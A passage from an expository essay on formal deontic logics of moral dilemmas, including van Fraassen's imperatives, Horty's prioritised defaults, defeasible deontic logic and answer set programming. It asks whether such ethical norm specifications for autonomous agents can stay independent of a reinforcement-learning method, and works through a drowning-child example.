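# Formal logics of moral dilemmas for autonomous agents, and whether they can be kept separate from the learning method

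## Moral dilemmas, the logic of obligation and agents that learn

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Philosophers have discussed moral dilemmas since Plato. In the twentieth century, logicians began to express them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Computer scientists have since adapted these logics for machines that act without a person deciding each step, as part of a wider field called machine ethics. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines that incorporate some ethical theory. They use an older division of the field into top-down designs, which start from a theory, bottom-up designs, which learn, and hybrids. In a hybrid, one part of the machine may reason about obligations while another learns how to behave.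 This raises the question of whether the description of a moral conflict stays the same when the learning method changes.

Most of what follows uses one example. An agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon. On the way, the agent sees a child drowning in a lake and does not have time to both save the child and keep the appointment. Nair uses almost the same example in *Moral Dilemmas*. Almost everyone finds it easy to conclude that the agent should break the promise.

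### Which conflicts are dilemmas

The usual account of why the lake case is easy comes from W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty counts in favour of an action, but another duty can outweigh it. Keeping the promise and rescuing the child are both prima facie duties. They conflict, but once the agent has taken every relevant consideration into account, the only overall obligation is to save the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* accordingly reserves "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other.

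A candidate for a genuine dilemma arises if a second child is in the water at the far end of the lake, just as close to drowning, and the agent has time to save only one. The best-known literary version is William Styron's *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The same precept applies to both children, and it makes little sense to say that a precept overrides itself.

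Being unsure which duty is weightier is different from facing a genuine dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had no other consolation. One of these duties may have been weightier, and the student could not tell which. Philosophers call that an epistemic conflict, and both sides of the debate accept that such conflicts happen. If the agent at the lake cannot tell whether the shape in the water is a child or a buoy, a closer look will settle what to do, but if it can clearly see two children, more information may not help.

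Writers use "moral dilemma" in different senses, which causes confusion between disciplines. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane write in *Moral Dilemmas* that psychologists typically apply the term to any choice that trades one moral value against another, which would include the promised lunch. They call a dilemma "genuine" when there are strong reasons against every option and it is appropriate to feel conflicted. A soldier who rightly leaves injured civilians behind to protect his comrades faces a genuine dilemma in this sense, even though one duty may well outweigh the other. They call situations in which every option is wrong "ultimate" dilemmas.

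An engineer cannot avoid all these problems by ranking the duties once and for all, with rescue above promises. Ross objected that the order is not stable, because the harm may be slight and the promise very important. A ranking also doesn't help in the case of the two children, since only one duty is involved.

### The axioms of standard deontic logic

Read O a as "a is obligatory", where a is a sentence about what happens or what the agent does. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if ... then". Standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents it, keeps the whole of ordinary propositional logic and adds two axioms and a rule:

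- **Distribution:** O(a → b) → (O a → O b). If it is obligatory that a brings b with it, and a is obligatory, then b is obligatory.
- **No conflicts:** O a → ¬O¬a. If a is obligatory, then not-a is not obligatory.
- **Necessitation:** if a is a theorem of the logic, so is O a.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, which is odd, but logicians mostly accept it as a convenience that gives the system a well-understood mathematical form. From the standpoint of any world, at least one possible world is acceptable, and O a is true exactly when a holds in all the acceptable worlds. The no-conflicts axiom is valid because there is always an acceptable world, and if O a and O¬a were both true, a would have to both hold and fail in it.

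Two further principles follow, and most of the argument about dilemmas depends on them. Inheritance is the principle that if a logically entails b, then O a → O b. Necessitation yields O(a → b), and distribution then gives O a → O b. Agglomeration is the principle that O a and O b together imply O(a ∧ b). The formula a → (b → (a ∧ b)) is a tautology, so by necessitation it is obligatory. Distribution then gives O a → O(b → (a ∧ b)), and applying distribution again gives O a → (O b → O(a ∧ b)).

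### Two routes to a contradiction

Let a stand for "the agent saves the near child" and b for "the agent saves the far child", and suppose that the agent faces a genuine dilemma. Write C for "can". The argument through agglomeration then runs as follows:

1. O a (the agent ought to save the near child).
2. O b (the agent ought to save the far child).
3. ¬C(a ∧ b) (the agent cannot save both).
4. O(a ∧ b), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
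5. O(a ∧ b) → C(a ∧ b), because "ought" implies "can".
6. C(a ∧ b), from 4 and 5, which contradicts 3.

The principle in line 5 is not an axiom of standard deontic logic, which has no symbol for ability. Philosophers add it because it seems true of advice. In Nair's example, telling Joan that she ought to draw a square circle is bad advice because, given the principle, it is certain to be false.

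A second derivation does without both agglomeration and "ought implies can". It starts from the same three premises. Write □ for "circumstances make it unavoidable that":

1. □(b → ¬a), from the fact that the agent cannot save both: saving the far child means not saving the near one.
2. □(b → ¬a) → (O b → O¬a), by a version of inheritance that covers practical as well as logical consequences.
3. O¬a, from O b and the two lines above.
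4. ¬O¬a, from O a by the no-conflicts axiom, which contradicts 3.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this derivation the more damaging, and that seems right. It is fairly easy to doubt that "ought" implies "can", but harder to doubt the no-conflicts axiom, which follows from two near-truisms: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible just when it is not forbidden. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed that moral dilemmas exist, thought that a deontic logic without the axiom would retain only truisms and paradoxes. Most of the debate has nonetheless been about agglomeration, perhaps because Bernard Williams's 1965 essay framed it that way.

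Both derivations depend on the fact that the children in the lake are too far apart for the agent to save both. Logic alone does not rule out saving two children, so without this fact O a and O b are consistent in standard deontic logic. A philosopher can stipulate the fact as part of the story, but an artificial agent must get it either from a designer who wrote it down or from what it has learned about swimming speeds and distances.

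### Why dropping one axiom is not enough

The obvious repair is to delete the no-conflicts axiom and keep everything else. The result is a disaster that logicians call deontic explosion. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) state it as the principle that O a and O¬a together imply O b, for any b whatever. Three steps lead there:

1. O a and O¬a give O(a ∧ ¬a), by agglomeration.
2. A contradiction entails anything, so a ∧ ¬a entails b.
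3. Therefore O b, by inheritance.

Suppose the agent had promised one friend to come to lunch and another friend to stay away from it. It would follow that the agent ought to save the drowning child, ought to let the child drown, and ought to set fire to the restaurant. This is because, in the possible-worlds picture, O a and O¬a can both be true only if no world is acceptable, and then every sentence holds trivially in all acceptable worlds. For a program that used such a logic, the result would arguably be worse than an error message, because the program would get the answer "obligatory" to every question.

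A logic that tolerates conflicting obligations must therefore also restrict agglomeration, inheritance, or the rule that a contradiction entails everything. Bas van Fraassen and John Horty are among those who built such logics.

### What philosophers gave up

Williams accepted moral dilemmas and rejected agglomeration. On his view, an agent can be obliged to do a and obliged to do b without being obliged to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Williams's picture of moral conflict but finds his remedy too crude, because it blocks even harmless applications of the rule. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration conditional on "ought implies can". Others, including Lemmon, took dilemmas as counterexamples to that principle. Rejecting it avoids the first contradiction but, as Nair points out, does not prevent explosion.

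Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) argued that moral dilemmas do not show that the underlying rules are inconsistent. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Save drowning children" meets this definition because there are possible worlds in which children only ever drown one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this does not help people who face conflicts in the actual world. It gives the example of a defence lawyer who owes confidentiality to a client and candour to the court, duties that are compatible in a world where clients never commit perjury. Similarly, a designer could prove that an autonomous agent's rules are consistent in Marcus's sense, and the agent could still face a conflict on its first day of use.

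Williams and Marcus also argued that Sartre's student does wrong whichever way he chooses, because guilt seems appropriate either way and is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong. The standard reply, from McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), is that some bad feeling is certainly appropriate, but it might be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic regrets the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he has failed in an obligation, which is the point in dispute. Nair thinks this reply is not decisive, since there may be some other way to tell guilt from regret.

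Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep the principles and conclude that there are no genuine dilemmas. For symmetrical cases, they propose that the overall obligation is disjunctive, an idea Nair traces to Alan Donagan. The agent ought to save one child or the other, O(a ∨ b), but neither O a nor O b is true, so both derivations lose their premises. This sounds natural in the lake case, where few people would say that a rescuer does wrong whichever child she saves, but much less natural for Sophie, whose every option seems forbidden.

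Examples cannot settle this dispute, because an opponent of dilemmas can always answer that one duty prevails and we do not know which. Someone building an agent does not have to settle it. Even if overall obligations never conflict, the agent must first represent the prima facie duties that do, and then work out which one prevails. Standard deontic logic cannot give obligations different weights, so opponents of dilemmas need a richer language almost as much as defenders do.

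### Obligations that a violation brings into force

The agent who saves the child and misses lunch still owes the friend something, at least an explanation. Ross made this observation about broken promises, and it introduces a different difficulty for the logic. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force when the agent has violated another obligation. Roderick Chisholm gave the classic example in 1963, with g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells his neighbours that he is coming":

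1. It ought to be that Jones goes to assist his neighbours: O g.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
4. Jones does not go: ¬g.

The four sentences describe an ordinary situation, and none of them follows from the others. But in standard deontic logic, distribution takes 1 and 2 to O t, while 3 and 4 give O¬t, and the no-conflicts axiom makes that a contradiction. Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form makes one of them redundant either way, because O(¬g → ¬t) follows from O g, and g → O t follows from ¬g. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reproduces the problem with a promise to keep and an apology to make if one breaks it, a case very close to the missed lunch.

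Most logicians concluded that conditional obligation needs its own notation, O(b | a), read "given a, b is obligatory". On one early reading, it is true when b holds in all the best worlds in which a holds. In the best worlds in which Jones stays at home, he does not announce a visit, and this conditional duty no longer clashes with his duty to go. Logicians still dispute when an agent may infer a plain O b from O(b | a) and the fact a. If the inference is allowed for any fact, a person who is going to commit a murder acquires an obligation to murder gently, even though the murder is still entirely avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common compromise, which allows the inference only once a is settled and nobody can change it. Under this compromise, an agent still standing on the shore ought to go in, and acquires the duties that come with having walked away only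 when it is too late to go back.

### An agent that learns

Nothing so far involves learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Its usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward.

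A version of the lake with one child needs only two states, *shore* and *away*. At the shore, the agent can walk on or wade in. Walking on always leads to *away* and earns a reward of 1 for the lunch. If the agent wades in, nine times in ten it brings the child out, earns 5 and moves to *away*. Otherwise it fails to reach the child, earns nothing and returns to the shore, where it can try again. Nothing further happens in *away*.

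Let V be the expected reward of always wading in. Then V = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × V, which gives V = 5, against 1 for walking on. The agent does not know these numbers at the start. It tries both actions many times, estimates the reward from each, and comes to prefer wading in. If the designer had set the reward for a rescue to x instead of 5, V would be x. So the trained agent rescues the child exactly when the designer has set a higher reward for a rescue than for lunch. With two children and equal rewards, the numbers tie, but they would also tie for two equally good sandwiches, so the tie does not mark the choice as a dilemma. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps a separate reward for each goal, at least avoids adding everything into one number.

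A logic needs statements to work on rather than numbers, and labels provide these. A label is a statement attached to a state; the shore, for example, has the label "a person is in the water". A designer can then write the norm "if a person is in the water, it is obligatory to wade in", and a reasoner can apply it at the shore before the agent has made any trials. Tolmeijer and colleagues report Moor's distinction between explicit and implicit ethical agents. An explicit agent has normative premises in its program or its reasoning, whereas an implicit one, such as an aircraft autopilot, behaves acceptably because its designers took care over safety. The lake agent is closer to an implicit agent when trained on rewards alone, and becomes a simple explicit agent with the norm and the label.

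Labels also have limits. In this model, *away* is the same state whether the agent saved the child or went to lunch, so there is no separate state to label with a duty to apologise to the friend. The designer would have to split *away* into two states, one for each history. Contrary-to-duty obligations regularly require this kind of change because they depend on what the agent did earlier, and a Markov state contains only as much of the past as the designer has built into it.

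### Three tests of independence

People who say that an agent's ethics is "separate" from its learning may mean quite different things. Three questions help make the claim precise.

1. Can the same description of the conflict serve different learners?
2. Can someone change the norms without retraining the agent?
3. Is the verdict on what the agent ought to do defined without reference to its rewards or its learned policy?

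The answers can come apart, as three ways of building the lake agent show.

Suppose the designer turns the norm into a penalty: the agent loses 10 points whenever it walks on while the label "a person is in the water" is true. Any learner that maximises reward can use this penalty, whether it stores its estimates in a small table or a large neural network, so the same description works with different learners. If the designer then adds an exception for agents that cannot swim, the trained policy does not change until someone retrains it. For this design, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

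Alternatively, a separate program could read the labels while the agent is running and block any action that the norms forbid. Editing that program changes the agent's conduct at once, with no retraining. But if there are two children in the lake and a norm against abandoning either, every action is forbidden, and the program still has to let one through. If the programmer has it choose the action the learner rates highest, the verdict depends on the learned policy, so two agents with identical norms and different training histories could get different verdicts. The answer to the third question is then yes in the easy cases but no in the dilemma, which is the case such a program would be built to handle.

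The third design defines the verdict entirely from labels, and it gets the label "a person is in the water" by reading a pattern of activity inside one particular neural network. The verdict is therefore independent of rewards and policy, as the third question requires. But if someone replaces the network, the label is lost and the norm has nothing to apply to, so the description does not carry over to another learner.

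The agent can also behave badly when the answer to the third question is yes. The norm at the shore obliges it to wade in, even if every policy it ever learns has it walk on to lunch.

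## Logics in which obligations can conflict

A logic for conflicting obligations can be too strong, so that one conflict makes everything obligatory, or too weak to support ordinary reasoning. John Horty devised a small example of ordinary reasoning that such a logic ought to preserve. Lou Goble, in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013), calls it the Smith Argument:

1. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service: O(f ∨ s).
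2. Smith ought not to fight in the army: O¬f.
3. So Smith ought to perform alternative service: O s.

In Horty's version the first premise comes from the laws of Smith's country and the second from his conscience. The two do not conflict, because Smith can satisfy both by doing the service.

Standard deontic logic derives line 3 in two steps. Agglomeration gives O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f), and inheritance then gives O s, because the conjunction entails s. Williams dealt with dilemmas by rejecting agglomeration, which removes the first step. Neither premise entails s on its own, so the logic can no longer derive O s from Smith's two obligations.

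### Separate operators for separate sources

One response to conflicts is to treat "ought" as ambiguous. Smith has a legal obligation from his country and a moral one from his conscience, so a logician can write two operators, each of which obeys all the standard axioms. A legal obligation to do a and a moral obligation to do not-a then don't contradict each other, just as someone can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Héctor-Neri Castañeda extended this approach by giving every norm-making institution its own operator.

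Goble has two objections. The first is that the Smith Argument becomes impossible to state, because neither the law nor Smith's conscience requires alternative service by itself, so neither operator can appear in the conclusion. To guide action, obligations need a common "ought" that draws on all the sources, and conflicts can arise again there. The second is that some conflicts have only one source. Marcus's example of twins who are both in danger, which has the same structure as the example of two children in a lake, involves a single principle and could involve a single authority.

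An engineer may still want to tag each rule with its source for record-keeping, but the tags do not remove the need to combine the rules, because the agent can only do one thing at a time.

### Obligations that follow from consistent commands

A more promising idea is to allow agglomeration only when the two obligations are consistent with each other. Smith then gets his conclusion, and nobody can combine O a with O¬a. Unfortunately, explosion comes back by another route. Suppose that O a and O¬a both hold, and let b be anything unrelated:

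1. O(a ∨ b), from O a by inheritance.
2. O((a ∨ b) ∧ ¬a), from line 1 and O¬a, since a ∨ b is consistent with ¬a.
3. O b, by inheritance, since the conjunction in line 2 entails b.

The agent that promised one friend to come to lunch and another to stay away is again obliged to set fire to the restaurant. Line 2 causes the problem by combining a ∨ b, which is obligatory only because a is, with the obligation that conflicts with a.

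Bas van Fraassen's *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973) avoids this by keeping track of the original imperatives. The paper mostly argues against the ban on dilemmas in standard deontic logic and only briefly sketches a replacement. Let I be the set of imperatives in force, each written as a sentence that is true when the imperative is fulfilled. Then O a is true exactly when a follows from some consistent subset of I.

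For Smith, the set I is {f ∨ s, ¬f}. The whole set is consistent and entails s, so O s is true. For the two incompatible promises, I is {a, ¬a}, and its only consistent subsets are {a}, {¬a} and the empty set. So O a and O¬a are both true, but O(a ∧ ¬a) is false. The three-line derivation now fails at line 2, because a ∨ b follows from {a} and ¬a follows from {¬a}, but no consistent subset entails both.

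A list of true O-sentences therefore no longer determines what else is obligatory. O(f ∨ s) and O¬f are both true when I is {f ∨ s, ¬f} and when I is {f, ¬f}, but O s is true only in the first case. So a program has to store the commands themselves, separately from what it derives from them.

The agent's obligations also depend on whether commands are given separately or joined by "and", a choice people do not usually make with this effect in mind. Suppose one friend tells the agent to come to lunch and send wine ahead, and another tells it to stay away. If "come" and "send wine" are separate imperatives, one consistent subset contains "stay away" and "send wine", so the agent ought to stay away and send the wine. If the first friend's request is a single imperative, no such subset exists, and that obligation does not follow.

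In *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, Goble (2009) examined several proposals for reasoning with conflicts. His own family of logics, called DPM, restricts inheritance rather than agglomeration. In these logics, O a passes to something that a entails only if a is permitted, meaning that O¬a does not hold. When O a and O¬a both hold, neither a nor ¬a is permitted, so nothing further follows from either and there is no explosion.

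The drawback shows up in the Smith example, where we can derive O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f) but need an extra premise to reach O s, namely that it is permissible to do the service and not fight. Critics complained that users of Goble's logics often have to add such premises by hand. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, start instead from a logic of Goble's in which prima facie obligations never agglomerate, and turn it into an adaptive logic. An adaptive logic applies a rule wherever it can and withdraws the result if the premises turn out to contain a relevant conflict. This seems closer to how people reason, but proofs are harder to check because a conclusion may later have to be withdrawn.

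### Horty's rules, priorities and stable sets

Van Fraassen's definition cannot express that rescuing the child matters more than lunch. Horty added a way to express this using default logic, which computer scientists had developed for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. His *Moral dilemmas and nonmonotonic logic* (1994) connected van Fraassen's sketch with that research. In a nonmonotonic logic, new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

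A default rule has the form "if X, then normally Y". The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, under the default rules that Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, ranking the Quaker rule above the Republican rule leaves a single acceptable set of conclusions, in which Nixon is a pacifist. Horty treats reasons for action in the same way. A default that the agent is entitled to use provides a reason for that default's conclusion.

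The definitions start from a set of facts, a set of default rules and a priority ordering that may leave some rules unranked. Take any set S of the rules and suppose that the agent is acting on exactly those. Relative to S, a rule is:

- **triggered** if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, entail its "if" part;
- **conflicted** if the facts, together with those conclusions, entail the negation of its "then" part;
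- **defeated** if some triggered rule has higher priority, and the conclusion of that rule, together with the facts, entails the negation of its "then" part.

S is stable when it contains exactly the rules that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty also excludes rules that support only each other in a circle, but this makes no difference in the lake example. An extension is everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in a stable set.

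The facts at the lake are that the agent has promised to meet a friend, that a child is drowning, and that the agent cannot both meet the friend and rescue the child. Call the rules *promise* ("if you promised to meet someone, meet them") and *rescue* ("if a child is drowning, rescue the child"). Both "if" parts are among the facts, so both rules are triggered whatever S is. There are four possible sets to check, first with *rescue* ranked above *promise* and then with no ranking:

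| Set S the agent acts on | Rules that pass, with *rescue* ranked higher | Rules that pass, with no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| neither rule | *rescue* | both |
| *promise* only | none | *promise* |
| *rescue* only | *rescue* | *rescue* |
| both rules | none | none |

A set is stable when the rules that pass are exactly the rules in the set. In the middle column this happens only in the third row. The set with only *promise* is not stable, because going to lunch rules out the rescue, which makes *rescue* conflicted, and the stronger rule defeats *promise*. The set with both rules is not stable either, because acting on both contradicts the facts, and since a contradiction entails everything, both rules become conflicted. With the ranking, there is therefore one stable set, and the agent should save the child.

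Without the ranking, nothing is defeated and there are two stable sets, one for lunch and one for the rescue. The designer has to supply the ranking, because the logic has no information about why children matter more than lunch. The case of the two children looks just like the right-hand column, with one rescue rule for each child, but no sensible designer would want to rank one of those rules above the other.

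Horty later allowed further default rules to determine the ranking. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the paper that preceded the book, also covers reasons that cancel other reasons without opposing them. If a camera reports a person in the water and the agent then learns that the camera is faulty, the agent loses its reason to think someone is there but gains no reason to think the lake is empty. The paper applies this framework to Jonathan Dancy's case for particularism, the view that morality does not rest on general principles.

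### One obligation or two

Two stable sets don't settle what the agent ought to do, because they can be read in two ways. On the conflict reading, an action is obligatory if it belongs to at least one extension. The agent then ought to save the near child and ought to save the far child, but has no obligation to save both, as in van Fraassen's result. On the disjunctive reading, something is obligatory only if it belongs to every extension. The agent then has only the obligation Donagan proposed, to save one child or the other. On both readings the agent ought to go into the water, since either rescue requires it.

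Goble explains why the disjunction is needed. Suppose that only prima facie duties conflict, and that a duty becomes overall only by outweighing its rivals. Neither twin's claim outweighs the other's, so the agent has no overall duty to save either and may save neither, which nobody accepts. Goble thinks that insisting one duty must outweigh the other doesn't help, because it just restates the original denial that there are dilemmas. The more widely accepted reply is the disjunctive one, that the agent has an overall duty to save one twin or the other.

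Goble sets three conditions for any account of this kind: prima facie duties can conflict but overall duties cannot, the standard principles hold for overall duties, and an agent in an unresolved conflict must fulfil at least one of the duties. Horty's disjunctive reading appears to meet all three. Each extension contains all its own logical consequences, so the set of sentences common to every extension does too, and that set is consistent as long as at least one extension is.

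The disjunctive reading gives some support to *Normative inconsistency and logical theories* (2013), a critique of defeasible deontic logics which argues that standard deontic logic can account for conflicting norms. On that reading, the overall obligations obey the standard axioms. But something other than those axioms has to determine which obligations these are, and people built defeasible logics to do that.

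The disjunctive reading is more convenient for choosing an action, because it never gives the agent a set of instructions it cannot follow. The conflict reading is better for dealing with what happens afterwards. On the conflict reading, an agent that saves the near child has broken an obligation to save the far one, so a further rule about explaining broken obligations to the people concerned would apply. On the disjunctive reading, the rule would not apply, because the agent has done everything it ought to have done.

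### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic also uses rules and priorities, but it produces a single set of conclusions. Legal theorists use it often because law is full of rules with exceptions. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins describe norms as if-then rules that lead from conditions to a conclusion.

A theory in this logic has facts, strict rules, defeasible rules and a superiority relation. If a strict rule's conditions certainly hold, so does its conclusion. An opposing rule can defeat a defeasible rule, and the superiority relation lists which rules take priority over which. Many versions also have defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. For example, "the agent cannot swim" might block the conclusion that it ought to wade in without establishing that it ought to stay on the shore.

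Leaving strict rules aside, a reasoner may conclude O a when some rule for O a applies and every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or is weaker than some applicable rule for O a.

For the lake case, the designer could write four rules. In two of them, the promise obliges the agent to go to lunch and not to attempt the rescue. In the other two, the drowning child obliges the agent to attempt the rescue and not to go to lunch. If the rules about the child are superior to the opposing rules about the promise, the agent ought to attempt the rescue and ought not to go to lunch, as in Horty's logic.

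If neither rule is superior to the other, each blocks the other and no obligation follows. Horty's logic would give two extensions and, on the disjunctive reading, an obligation to do one thing or the other. The basic form of defeasible deontic logic has no disjunctions in its conclusions, so in the two-children case the agent has no obligation to save anyone, like Goble's agent who watches television. The designer can prevent this by adding a rule such as "if anyone is drowning, go into the water", but has to think of it beforehand.

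Governatori and Mullins ask whether a logic should allow someone to derive permissions from conflicting norms. If "permitted" means only that no prohibition follows, then every action governed by deadlocked rules is permitted. In the lake example, the agent would be permitted to rescue the child and also permitted to leave the child in the water. A designer who wants the agent to stop and ask a person instead needs a logic that distinguishes actions that no rule restricts from actions on which the rules are deadlocked.

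They also ask whether norms should be closed under logical implication. If they are not, an obligation to rescue the child does not automatically create an obligation to miss lunch. This is why the example needed four rules. With only two, the reasoner would not treat "go to lunch" and "attempt the rescue" as opposites, and it would derive both obligations without detecting a conflict. In Horty's logic, the fact that the agent cannot do both is enough to produce the conflict. An advantage of leaving out closure is that unwanted obligations such as O(a ∨ b) do not accumulate, so there are fewer obligations from which explosion can arise.

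This logic produces a single set of conclusions, which makes it attractive for machines that must act quickly. Emery Neufeld and colleagues used it in a supervisor that checks a trained agent's actions.

### Weighing violations in answer set programming

In answer set programming, the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a general-purpose solver searches for one. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, point out that ethical rules tolerate exceptions and that answer set programming can express those exceptions. A typical rule has the form "if A is true, and there is no reason to believe B, then C". The solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy all the rules and contain nothing without support. A program may have one answer set, several or none.

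Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use this method for obligations. A hard constraint excludes any answer set that violates it. Violating a weak constraint only adds a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first and uses lower levels only to break ties, so a reduction at a lower level can never make up for an increase at a higher one.

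They start from a common core of rules. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints rule out any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent neglects an obligation or does something forbidden. Each obligation or prohibition adds a penalty of 1 at the lowest priority level, so the solver avoids unnecessary ones.

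Their main example of a conflict has a parent who has agreed to meet a friend for dinner and whose child then needs to go to hospital. Failing to derive the obligation to help the child costs 1 at level 3, and failing to derive the obligation to meet the friend costs 1 at level 2. A hard constraint says that she cannot do both. The comparison then runs as follows:

| Obligation in the answer set | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
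|---|---|---|---|
| help the child | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| meet the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Helping the child takes priority at level 3, and the solver returns a single answer set containing that obligation. If the designer gives both duties the same level and weight, they tie and there are two best answer sets, which resemble Horty's pair of extensions. But a program that requests only one answer set will get no sign of the tie, so the designer has to request all the best answer sets for the agent to recognise a dilemma.

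Unlike the priorities in Horty's ranking, weights can be added together. Hatschka and colleagues give a case in which three lesser obligations together matter as much as one greater one. Each of the three gets weight k and the greater one gets 3k, all at the same level. In Horty's logic as defined above, a stronger rule defeats weaker rules one at a time, so the number of weaker rules makes no difference.

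The drawback of this is that every obligation becomes comparable with every other. Hatschka and colleagues call this a peculiar feature of their approach and accept that some systems of norms may need solutions that are not comparable. Sartre's student is an example. Goble distinguishes him from the rescuer of the twins, whose two duties have equal weight, because loyalty to France and loyalty to a mother may be too different to weigh against each other at all. If the student's duties had equal weight, any small extra consideration, such as a promise to mend his mother's roof, would settle the matter, which seems absurd.

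Their procedure for assigning levels can create priorities that the designer didn't intend. The designer draws an arrow from each more important obligation to each less important one. Obligations with no outgoing arrow get level 2. The designer removes these, gives level 3 to the obligations that now have no outgoing arrow, and so on. Suppose the designer ranks rescue above keeping promises but compares neither with caring for a parent. Promises and parental care both get level 2 and rescue gets level 3, so rescue outranks parental care.

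With this method, the designer must also decide how to treat an emergency. Hatschka and colleagues distinguish an exception, which cancels an obligation, from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which leaves the original obligation in force. The standard illustration is a holiday cottage that must not have a fence, but whose fence must be white if it has one, with an exemption for cottages by the sea. By the sea, a fence breaks no rule and can be any colour. Inland, a white fence still breaks the rule against fences, but it meets the obligation that applies once there is a fence. If a drowning child is an exception to the duty to keep promises, an agent that misses lunch to rescue the child owes its friend nothing. If the duty to rescue merely outranks the promise, a weak constraint can require an apology whenever the agent does not turn up. Ross's view of broken promises favours the second treatment.

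### Where learning can enter

The definitions in these logics refer to facts, rules, rankings and weights, and never to learning concepts such as a reward earned over time, a transition probability or a policy. An agent trained by any method could therefore use the same rules, provided that something supplies the facts in the right vocabulary. In principle, then, these logics pass the first test of independence, which is whether one description can serve different learners, but so would any description that doesn't refer to learning.

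The second test is whether someone can change the norms without retraining. Moving *rescue* below *promise* in Horty's ranking changes the conclusion at once. Whether the agent's conduct also changes depends on how the designer has connected the logic to the agent, which the logic does not specify.

The logics do better on the third test. Given the facts, the rules and the ranking or weights, the agent's obligations do not depend on its learned preferences. The costs in answer set programming measure unfulfilled norms in a single situation. The agent does not accumulate them by trial and error, though they may look like rewards.

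However, the designer could have the system learn the ranking. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx, an adviser on medical dilemmas that learns from examples when one action takes precedence over another. Researchers have also used Horty's logic to build a reinforcement-learning agent that learns which reasons take priority. The obligations such a system derives depend on the cases or feedback it has learned from, even though learning doesn't change its definition of "obligatory".

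A learner can also decide what to do when nothing settles the conflict. On Horty's disjunctive reading, it would choose which child to save, but it would still be obligated to save one of them, whatever it preferred. With a deadlock in defeasible deontic logic, it would be free to save neither. So the harm a badly trained policy can do in a dilemma depends partly on which logic the designer picked.

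Obligations to maintain something create a less obvious dependence on learning. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "See to it that the child stays dry." Besides not splashing the child, the agent may have to keep the child indoors because rain is on the way. The researchers concede that such obligations can be cumbersome to encode, and suggest that logics with operators for time may be better suited to them. To apply the norm, the agent must predict what will happen after each action, and a learning agent's predictions may come from the same experience that shaped its policy.

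## One dilemma written for both a learner and a reasoner

A logical reasoner needs a dilemma written as sentences, while most learning methods need it written as numbers. *Cake, death, and trolleys* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2018) writes one dilemma both ways to show that a general representation for learning and logical reasoning is feasible. It does not claim that its representation is the best or the most practical.

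Their wider aim was a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing systems. Engineers who build ethical machines start from different moral theories, and companies may keep design details secret. Giving every machine the same dilemmas would at least let people compare the machines' choices.

### Cake, lorries and trolleys

Bjørgen and colleagues use "dilemma" loosely, for a choice between two options that at first look morally equivalent to the agent. They describe three classes of dilemma.

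Dilemmas in moral philosophy are cases like the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers use such cases to find weaknesses in a theory. Under the simplest form of utilitarianism, one should divert the trolley, but by the same reasoning a surgeon should kill a healthy person whose organs would save five patients, which is much harder to accept.

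Common sense dilemmas are easy for people but not for machines. In "cake or death", which also has a version for reinforcement learning, a system must choose between baking its user a cake and killing them. No obligations conflict, so this is not a moral dilemma in the stricter sense. But a machine with no information that killing is wrong has no reason to prefer the cake.

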